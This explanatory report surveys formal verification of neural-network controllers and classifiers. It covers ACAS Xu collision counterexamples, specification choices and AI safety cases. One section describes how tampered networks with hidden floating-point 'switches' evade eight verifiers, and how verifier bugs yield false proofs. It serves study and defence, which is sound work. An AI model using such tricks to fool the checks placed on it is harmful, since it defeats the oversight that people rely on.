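Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an understanding of how a network works to shorten proofs about it, whereas statistical methods treat the network as a black box. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and 8,320 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy across all 16.8 million possible inputs.

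Gross and colleagues found that these networks solve the task with a simple method. They give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each number as for the number below it, and then copy the number that gets the most. Proofs that rely more on this explanation have fewer cases to check.

| Proof | Method | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
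| Cubic | Check inputs with at most three different numbers, and bound the rest from those | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proof guarantees much less because its explanation of the network isn't exact. Each part of the network also contains small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. In some of the shortest proofs, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained error a key obstacle to the method.

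They also found that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks, and cites further work on these proofs from 2024 and 2025.

Language models have too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. A proof for all inputs would therefore need an explanation of the model accurate enough to cover nearly everything it does. It would also need a formal definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most questions people ask.

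### Language models and large robot policies

The largest attention-based network in any of these proofs is in the braking study. The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. Even VGG16, an image classifier and the competition's largest network, is thousands of times smaller than the leading language models.

Large robot policies are in a similar position. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. The closest verification work covers much simpler controllers. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets fast enough for a robot to use them while it plans. They tested the method on quadrotors, on robots that push a T-shaped block (including a physical robot), and on problems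 with up to 72 dimensions. Their controllers receive an estimate of the state, not images or instructions. For some tasks, the model of the plant is also a neural network. The computed set then contains everything the model predicts, but the real block may move differently.

None of these works proves a behavioural property of a frontier language model, such as that no prompt can make it reveal a password it was told to keep secret. None of them proves that a vision-language-action policy is safe, either. A proof can still cover a small program that filters such a model's output, as it did the filter for the water tank. If the program passes on only database commands that read data, the model cannot delete records through it, whatever the model's weights are.

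## When have proofs about controllers turned out to mislead?

Researchers have documented cases where a correct proof misled because the proven property was weaker than it sounded, or because the model differed from the real system. They have also documented proofs that were wrong because the verifier contained an error.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

Verifiers have proved many open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for instance that most of them never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These properties concern single pieces of advice, and one sensible piece of advice is not enough to keep two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the whole sequence of advice keeps them apart. The networks are an early prototype, so the results do not apply to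 any fielded version of ACAS Xu.

Bak and Tran made the task as easy as they could for the networks. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Every encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. An encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

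Earlier forward analyses of these networks had covered only small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran instead worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide the collision states into cells by position, speed, heading and latest advisory.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn that the advisory demands.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they really issue that advisory.
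4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that cell. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, it is the start of an encounter that ends in a collision.

The third step would normally involve infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran changed the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This quantized system has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on each. When the method finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay it on the original system, without rounding. If the original avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and try again.

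The first attempt covered all speeds in the system's range and divided the collisions into 1.27 million cells. Finding a collision that also happened in the original system usually took less than a minute. The table describes four such encounters.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear |
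| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is clear of the intruder's path until the network turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The network keeps advising right turns until the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from left to right as the intruder passes directly behind, and the aircraft later collide |

The second encounter is the most worrying. The intruder approaches from behind at almost ten times the aircraft's speed. If both kept their starting velocities, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. The network advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds and then right turns for the remaining 54, which bring the aircraft within 254 feet of the intruder.

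Bak and Tran suspect that the problem in the last encounter comes from how the network receives the intruder's bearing. An intruder directly behind can have a bearing of either −180 or 180 degrees, so the input can jump from one end of its range to the other even when the aircraft have barely moved.

### What simulation missed, and what the proof covers

Random testing finds some of these collisions but misses the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. They simulated another 150 million in which the aircraft were also converging vertically, and found about seven collisions in total. A test of 1.5 million such encounters would usually have found none. In all the simulated collisions, the aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964 feet per second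 in the case in the table.

Engineers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing how many near collisions occur in simulation with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed. They proved the quantized system safe for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in 32 minutes. Those speeds are above an airliner's cruising speed, and the networks are meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. For speeds from 950 to 1,000, the proof failed and the search produced the third encounter in the table.

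Even within the restricted range, the proof applies only to the system with rounding, not to the original. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the whole 500-foot zone between checks, since crossing takes them half a second. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time.

A proof over a narrower range would have looked more reassuring. With the aircraft's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, the quantized system passed in about a minute. An earlier project had used 227 hours of processor time to prove a similar, simpler system safe at the same speeds.

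### When the timing model changes the answer

In the 2026 closed-loop competition, three tools proved the pendulum specification and a fourth, immrax, refuted it. They disagreed because immrax models the controller as acting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues show a run that begins at the top corner of the starting set and still has an angle above 1 radian after half a second.

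A simpler loop shows how a controller can do worse when it reacts at every instant. A state x starts at 1 and changes at a rate equal to the control signal u, which the controller sets to −x. If the controller acts continuously, x falls to e⁻¹, or about 0.368, after one second. If it acts every 0.05 seconds, each step multiplies x by 0.95, and after 20 steps x is about 0.358. The sampled controller reduces x slightly faster because it holds each control signal for the whole step, even though x is shrinking. The sampled loop therefore meets a specification that x must be below 0.36 after one second, while the continuous loop fails it.

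Slower sampling can have the opposite effect. If the same controller acted only every 2.5 seconds, each step would multiply x by −1.5 and the loop would become unstable. So neither model is a conservative approximation of the other, and a proof about one does not carry over to the other.

A physical pendulum with a digital controller is closer to the sampled model, but it also has friction, sensor error and a delay between reading the angle and applying the torque, all of which the benchmark omits. The specification also fails when the pendulum's motion is approximated in 0.05-second steps, as in the CLIPPER tests, so a fairly small change to the model is enough to reverse the result.

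In a 2020 case study, Ivanov and colleagues compared proofs with real driving for a small autonomous racing car steered by neural networks using laser range readings. In surroundings similar to the modelled ones, the verification results correlated strongly with safe driving. However, the real sensor also produced patterns of faulty readings. The verifiers could handle only about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

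### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so rounding affects both the network and the verifier. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem for Reluplex. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that an attacker can exploit it by constructing images that violate a verifier's guarantee. It concludes that a verifier that doesn't account for rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or malicious networks.

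A more careful verifier can allow for its own rounding errors and so give correct bounds on the exact mathematical function. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this is not enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute that function either. Its output depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. So

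(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once. On some systems it changes from run to run.

Szász and colleagues used sums like these as hidden switches. They added a few units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These units compute such a sum and change the network's answers if the result differs from the expected one. With one of these switches, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, on the same graphics processor and with the same library.

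Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on networks with different switches. All of them detected the easiest switch that depends on the order of addition, but missed the hardest one and a switch that depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The hardest switch never activated in any environment the researchers tried, so missing it matters less in practice. The precision switch did activate, and it could affect anyone who verifies a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then deploys it in 32-bit.

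These attacks only work if someone tampers with the network. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when an output is very close to a limit. Such differences did matter in the 2025 competition for single-network verifiers, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and these contradicted more of the other tools' proofs. One tool, SobolBox, went from 55 incorrect results to 437.

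Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network when outputs are extremely close to a limit.

Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a verifier could solve the problem, though they do not offer one that does. If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier that follows that order and the same rounding rules gives valid bounds. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, is another option. Bak and Tran's method avoids part of the problem because it runs the network instead of bounding its outputs, but the aircraft's computer would still have to produce the same outputs as the one used for the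 proof.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug. Bugs are hard to notice when one tool reports a proof and no other tool can settle the question. In the 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every vision transformer question, and nobody had a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

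Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on cases with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They then discarded every planted counterexample that strong automated attacks could find, leaving 206 in 26 networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

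Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs. The table shows the affected networks.

| Verifier | Affected networks | Planted counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2 with average pooling | 10 | 10 when splitting by unit, 7 when splitting by input |
| NeuralSAT | The same 2 | 10 | 10 when splitting by unit, 4 when splitting by input |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh units and 2 vision transformers | 30 | 29 |

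PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could run the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they use the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

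Agreement between verifiers is therefore weaker evidence when they share code. CROWN-Reach, which proved many of the closed-loop results in the 2026 competition, also relies on auto_LiRPA. The controllers there are plain networks without pooling layers, so this bug would not have affected those results.

Scoring in the single-network competition is meant to discourage false claims. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 checks and gave one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and gave 94 incorrect results. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 incorrect results. Five of the 13 tools gave none, including Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, which solved 3,108 checks.

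These figures are only a rough guide to how often verifiers give false proofs. They include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, which is a less dangerous mistake. But the organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no other tool refutes still earns points.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

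A verifier's finding that a property holds is harder to check than a counterexample, because the finding depends on every step of the search. Some verifiers therefore record the search in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check.

The small network u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows what such a record contains. To prove that u never reaches 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, the verifier assumes that it does and derives a contradiction in each case:

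- If x is at least 0, then u = x. Since x is at most 1, this gives 1.5 ≤ u = x ≤ 1, which is impossible.
- If x is at most 0, then u = −x. Since −x is at most 1, this gives 1.5 ≤ u = −x ≤ 1, which is also impossible.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the arithmetic is right, without checking how the verifier chose the cases. For a larger network, each case comes with a list of multipliers, which the checker uses to add up the linear constraints and confirm that the total is a contradiction. If the verifier has a bug, the record will fail the check.

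The drawback is that these proofs can be very large, since a search that ends in a million cases leaves a million contradictions to check. Zhou and colleagues also note that each existing method of this kind works with only one verifier, so it cannot check results from most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, the competition does not require a proof when a tool reports that a property holds. It accepted all 1,982 such reports from α,β-CROWN in the 2026 main track without one.

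Certificates such as Lyapunov functions have a similar weakness, because a bug in the network verifier that checks them could make it accept a false one. The *Vancomycert* proof about drug doses likewise depends on Marabou's result being correct. Marabou's known errors involve other types of network, so nothing suggests that this result is wrong. A checkable record from Marabou would remove the need to trust it, but the computer running the dosing network could still round its numbers differently.

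## Where did the specifications come from?

A separate checker can remove doubts about the verifier, but somebody still has to choose what to prove. A verifier cannot detect that a specification is the wrong one. If the required gap between two cars were one centimetre, a proof that they keep it would still be valid.

### The near mid-air collision zone

The best-established specification in these proofs comes from aviation's definition of a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Engineers count these events because real collisions are too rare for good statistics. Simulators can also treat aircraft as points, because the definition doesn't depend on their shapes.

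Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) traced the history of the definition in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. From 1948 onwards, researchers collected reports of near misses without an agreed distance for what counted as one. A study group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settled on 500 feet in the late 1960s, with no separate vertical limit. In the 1970s, one researcher used 250 feet and others tried values from about 300 to 1,500. The present zone dates from a 1983 safety study of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. People who had worked on TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that aircraft size was one of the main considerations and that rounding in altimeter readings was a smaller one.

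*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) attributes both numbers to the FAA group, which relied on pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses. If Weinert and colleagues are right, only the 500 feet can have come from that group.

The zone is therefore a convention, though it has been used for decades. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 10%. It also describes the risk ratio, an internationally accepted safety measure that uses the zone to compare the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the avoidance system. Weinert and colleagues, however, consider the zone too large for encounters between small drones, many of which have wingspans of 15 feet or less.

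*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses the standard definition, and Bak and Tran took their collision states from it. They took the operating conditions, such as the range of speeds, from the networks' training ranges.

Sasaki and colleagues describe the full near mid-air collision zone, but the specification for the VerticalCAS benchmark in the closed-loop competition requires only that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. The aircraft are still horizontally separated when the benchmark ends, so none of the violations the tools found is a near mid-air collision, although some might have led to one later.

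### The table behind the ACAS Xu networks

When a network replaces an older controller, the obvious specification is to do what the older controller did. The standards group RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Its networks replaced a table of scores, which engineers computed by optimisation, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

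Agreement with the table is reassuring only if the table is good, and it is not always clear what agreement means, because the table scores only a finite grid of situations while a network also covers the situations in between. Katz and colleagues note that the network can sometimes outperform the table for this reason. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulation. For VerticalCAS, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) found small differences between the networks and the table that may or may not affect performance.

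The ten ACAS Xu properties do not require agreement with the table. Katz and colleagues, who published the properties, do not say who drafted them. Two of the five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped design the network version of the system, so the properties had expert input, but the paper cites no regulation or standard for them. It gives three aims: no unnecessary turns, no stray advice inside a region where the advice should be uniform, and no strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. It illustrates these aims with a map of the network's advice for a head-on encounter, drawn from a finite sample of inputs.

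Convenience seems to have played a part in the choice of exact numbers. Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The networks rescale their inputs, and on that scale the three limits are 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45. Someone probably chose round numbers on the networks' scale rather than distances and speeds that mean something to pilots.

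The formulas are also much narrower than their English descriptions. In English, Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formula covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction, which is less than a thousandth of all headings. It also excludes any intruder within 40 degrees of straight ahead.

Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at a distance of 250 to 400 feet, and it applies to the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. Every situation it covers is therefore already a near mid-air collision. The turn might still prevent an actual collision, but a proof of property 5 cannot show that the network prevents near mid-air collisions.

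Verification sometimes changed the experts' minds about what they wanted. When property 2 failed on 35 networks, they concluded that the property was too strict. But the failure of property 8 counted as a fault because the network's output didn't match the table.

The taxiing benchmark reverses the usual order by deriving its specification from the trained network. A set of linear formulas approximates the network, and the property to prove is that the network stays within a margin of them. A successful proof shows only that the formulas describe the network well, so the network could still steer badly.

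### Physical and clinical limits

Some specifications start from a known limit on a quantity. The power-grid benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe has four kinds of limit. The power entering and leaving each junction must balance, and each line must stay within its rating, each generator within its capacity, and each voltage within its range. The first is a law of physics and the others come from the equipment, so grid engineers would recognise all four.

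For vancomycin, the limit is the concentration above which the drug endangers the kidneys. *Vancomycert* cites a study in which the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients, which shows why a limit is needed. The limit is a parameter, C_safe, that must be set before the network is checked. The proof therefore depends on clinicians supplying the right value.

The verifier also influenced the specification. Marabou proves a property by searching for a violation. A violation of "at most C_safe" is a concentration strictly above C_safe, and Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. The researchers therefore required the concentration to stay strictly below the limit. But a patient who is already exactly at the limit cannot meet that condition, even with no dose at all. They solved this by splitting the specification in two:

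- Up to 99% of the limit, the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose must stay strictly below C_safe.
- From 99% to 100% of the limit, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount ε, which they treat as zero.

For the same reason, the requirement that doses are never negative became a requirement that they are always positive. The researchers met it by adding a small constant to the network's output, so the controller they verified never prescribes a dose of zero.

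The cruise-control specification requires a gap of at least 10 + 1.4v metres at speed v, which resembles a driver's rule of thumb. Sasaki and colleagues give no source for either number. If both cars travel at speed v and can brake equally hard, they have the same braking distance, but the following car also travels v metres for every second before it reacts. The required gap therefore leaves at least 10 metres to spare if that car reacts within 1.4 seconds. The gap may be too small if the car in front can brake harder.

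The docking specification is also partly based on physics. Its speed limit is 0.2 + 2nd, where d is the distance to the other spacecraft and n is that spacecraft's orbital rate, about one orbit every 102 minutes. The orbital rate comes from the mission, but Sasaki and colleagues do not explain the 0.2 or the factor of 2.

### Small changes should not change the answer

No engineering or medical limit applies to the pixels of an image. Researchers instead use a requirement that seems reasonable for any classifier, which is that similar inputs should get the same answer. They usually define "similar" with an Lp ball, the set of all inputs x′ within a distance ε of a known input x:

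‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The letter p specifies how to measure distance. The most common choice in verification is p = ∞, which measures distance as the largest change to any single coordinate. In the vision-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, so each of the 3,072 colour values in an image may move up or down by at most one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

This is a poor match for what people mean by "similar". If a camera moves enough to shift a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by 255 steps. The two photographs look the same, but the second is far outside the ball around the first. The ball also contains countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce.

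A larger ball may contain inputs that need different answers. At some distance between the aircraft, the correct ACAS Xu advice has to change from "clear of conflict" to a turn. Two encounters just on either side of that distance are almost identical but need different advice, so a correct network cannot be robust at both. Katz and colleagues therefore expect that acceptable thresholds will have to be set separately for each input. The traffic-sign benchmark instead applies the same five values of ε (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps) to every image.

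Robustness is also a requirement about consistency, not correctness. A network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust, however large the ball.

There is still a good case for using Lp balls. A network that changes its answer when no colour value moves by more than one step is clearly faulty, so a counterexample in a small ball is informative even if a proof is less so. Images that no camera could produce also matter, because an attacker who can alter a digital image directly can use them. For controllers that read a few sensors, a ball can be exactly the right set. If an altimeter is accurate to within 10 feet, its possible readings are those within 10 feet of the true altitude. The definition also needs no expert knowledge and fits the boxes that verifiers accept, so researchers can apply it to any classifier and compare tools on equal terms.

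Some benchmarks replace the ball with more realistic changes. MetaRoom considers tiny movements of a camera in a room, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to compute the images that the camera would see, then records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The result is still a box, so it includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

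Another benchmark uses a network that has learned to slant handwritten digits. A second network estimates a typical slant for each image, and the specification covers a range around that estimate. This is closer to how handwriting varies, but the proof depends on how realistic the generated digits are, as it does for the generated runway images.

### Specifications chosen for the benchmark

A benchmark has to distinguish good verifiers from bad ones, so its problems can't be trivial or too hard for any of them to solve. The need for suitable difficulty can determine the specification as much as the application does.

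In the power-grid benchmark, the limits come from engineering, but the proofs allow predictions to break them by a set tolerance. The benchmark's creators tuned both this tolerance and the allowed variation in demand by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that worsens the violation, while keeping the input within the permitted range. A grid operator would instead base the tolerance on how much overload the equipment can survive. The creators acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

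The vision-transformer benchmark contains only difficult questions. Its creators ran the same kind of attack from 1,000 starting points per image, as well as a basic verifier. For each network, they then randomly selected 100 of the images that neither the attack nor the verifier had settled.

The share of questions a tool proves therefore differs from the share of images on which the network is robust. Suppose the attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 images and the basic verifier proves 600, leaving 100 for the benchmark. If a better verifier proves 62 of those, the benchmark result is 62%, but the network is robust on between 662 and 700 of the original 1,000 images.

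The CIFAR-100 benchmark drops the easy proofs too, but keeps some images with known attacks, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Other specifications have no application. In each question about the lattice networks, the verifier must determine whether the output stays above or below a random number, with the direction also chosen at random. The questions that encode 3-SAT problems exist only because their answers are known in advance.

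Even the time limits were set for organisational reasons. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, and 186 ACAS Xu checks limited to 116 seconds each total almost exactly that.

In the closed-loop competition, the two double-pendulum controllers are tested against different specifications, with wider limits for the "less robust" controller. Tools proved that controller's specification and refuted the one for the "more robust" controller. Because the limits differ, these results do not show that the "less robust" controller is better. Sasaki and colleagues give no reason for either set of limits.

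These choices are reasonable for comparing tools. They become a problem only when someone cites the results as evidence that a network is safe to use.

### Demonstrations, laws and language models

Several of the competition's controllers learned from demonstrations of good behaviour, which are easier to collect than formal rules. The unicycle's network, for example, imitates a conventional controller that plans ahead. But demonstrations do not show which departures from them would be harmful. For each of these benchmarks, the creators wrote separate goals and limits rather than using agreement with the demonstrations as the specification. Similarly, the vancomycin network learned from simulated dosing records, but its safety limit came from medicine.

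An existing proof is a stronger starting point. Teuber and colleagues took their specification for collision-avoidance networks from a control envelope that others had already proved safe, so trust in it depends on that proof's model of the aircraft.

Laws and standards state what society wants, but someone has to translate them into formal specifications. The safeNLP benchmark takes one of its two topics from a European law that requires chatbots to say they are not human when a user asks. It starts from sentences in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box around each sentence's variants. The language model Vicuna wrote some of those variants.

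The law concerns what the chatbot answers, but the specification covers only whether a classifier recognises the question, so a chatbot could pass the check and still lie. The specification also depends on whether Vicuna's paraphrases keep the meaning of the original, which the verifier cannot check.

Software can make the last stage of translation more reliable. The vancomycin researchers wrote their specification in a language called Vehicle, using ordinary units such as kilograms and degrees. Vehicle then produced both the queries for Marabou and the assumptions for the Rocq proof, which keeps the two consistent, but it cannot detect a mistake in the original specification.

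People make such mistakes too. The competition's description of VerticalCAS gives the required rates of climb and descent as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, but the system uses feet per minute. Even 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. The description also states that the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation falls by one each second, but its formula adds one. An expert would notice both errors immediately, but a program that followed the text literally would model the wrong system.

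### What the sources have in common

The most convincing of these specifications describe failure in terms of a few quantities that instruments can measure. A near mid-air collision depends on two distances, an overdose on one concentration, and an unsafe gap on a distance and a speed. People had also agreed that these outcomes were failures before anyone tried to verify a network. In aviation, reaching that agreement took decades, during which people proposed several competing definitions.

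Specifications for images and language lack this foundation because no instrument measures whether two pictures show the same thing or two sentences have the same meaning. Researchers instead use a box of nearby inputs, a learned generator or a set of paraphrases. The proofs can be equally rigorous, but the formula is less closely tied to what people care about.

| Source of the specification | Example | What vouches for it |
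|---|---|---|
| Engineering definition | Near mid-air collision zone | Decades of use in safety studies, and international acceptance of a measure based on it |
| Older controller | Agreement with the ACAS Xu table | The optimisation and simulated encounters behind the table |
| Expert judgement | The ten ACAS Xu properties | The experience of the networks' designers |
| Physical or clinical limit | Power-line ratings, maximum drug concentration | Equipment data and medical evidence |
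| Rule of thumb | Gap of 10 + 1.4v metres in cruise control | A simple calculation, if both cars brake equally hard |
| Existing proof | Control envelope for collision avoidance | The earlier proof and its model of the aircraft |
| Generic mathematics | Same answer throughout an Lp ball | A general expectation about classifiers |
| Learned model | Slanted digits, paraphrased questions | The realism of what the model generates |
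| Needs of the benchmark | Tolerance in the power-grid benchmark, random limits for lattice networks | Usefulness for comparing verifiers |

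## What would a safety case for an advanced AI system have to show?

A safety case has to support a decision, such as whether a company should release a model to the public, whereas a proof about a controller establishes one precise statement. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and cars. Interest among AI researchers dates mostly from 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention safety cases in their safety frameworks.

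### The parts of the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks the capability to make cyberattacks worse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands part of that template with invented details to study how much confidence such an argument deserves.

The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The supporting subclaims are that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

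Testing cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the expanded argument relies on the company noticing a new attack and taking the model offline within seven days. The table shows how the parts of the argument relate.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | States what the decision depends on | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Subclaims | Break a claim into parts that are easier to support | The company detects a new attack within 1 day, revises its safety case within 5 and takes the model offline within 1 |
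| Argument | Explains why the subclaims establish the claim above | The three periods add up to 7 days if each step starts as soon as the last one ends |
| Evidence | Supports the lowest claims directly | A successful drill of the emergency shutdown |
| Context | States the conditions under which the case applies | This model, with the present monitoring and the attackers known today |
| Residual doubt | Records a weakness that the company has decided to accept | Detection may sometimes take longer than a day |

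If the subclaims about the three periods hold and there are no delays between the periods, the seven-day limit follows as rigorously as a step in a proof. The uncertainty comes from the evidence for the subclaims. For example, a successful drill is evidence that a real shutdown would be fast, but it cannot guarantee that.

Safety engineers call a reason for doubting part of the argument a defeater. A defeater can apply to the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If a real shutdown once took three days, that contradicts the claim. If the drill's records are unreliable, the evidence is weak. If staff might hesitate when a real shutdown would cost the company money, even a genuine drill may not show what would happen in an emergency.

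Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby developed. In this method, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim. The company has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk and accept what remains as a residual doubt.

The last option, accepting the risk of slow detection, is difficult for novel attacks because the company has to estimate how much damage an undetected attack could do without knowing anything about the attack. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other kinds of harm from advanced AI.

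They also recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, because a company that wants to release its model has a motive to find its own argument convincing. External reviewers of a missile-defence system, for instance, found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

### How confident can anyone be?

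A safety case can use probability both within a claim and to express confidence that the claim is true. Kong and colleagues proved that their pendulum swings up with a probability of at least 0.95, and that number is part of their claim. How sure we should be that the claim is true depends instead on the verifier and the model of the pendulum.

Assurance 2.0 includes a simple way to calculate the second kind of probability. If a claim needs n independent parts to be true, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the confidence in it is

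P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Even if the parts are related, the total doubt is at most the sum of the individual doubts, which gives a lower bound on P.

The seven-day argument has seven parts. Three are the links from evidence to subclaims. Each link needs a further condition, such as that the drill resembled a real emergency, and the seventh part is the condition that there are no delays between steps. Barrett and colleagues tried plausible-looking figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three links. Multiplication gave a confidence of only 20% in the seven-day limit, and the lower bound was zero. To reach 95%, all seven parts would need a probability of about

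0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

A full safety case has many more parts. With 100 of them, each would need 99.95%.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Replacing one vague claim with three careful ones improves an argument but usually lowers the product. The three subclaims are also related, since the same team and budget may support all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute numbers and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments. Practitioners are more sceptical. Of the 19 whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

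Confidence can also go up when several different kinds of evidence support the same claim. One measure of what a piece of evidence E contributes to a claim C is

log( P(C given E) / P(C) )

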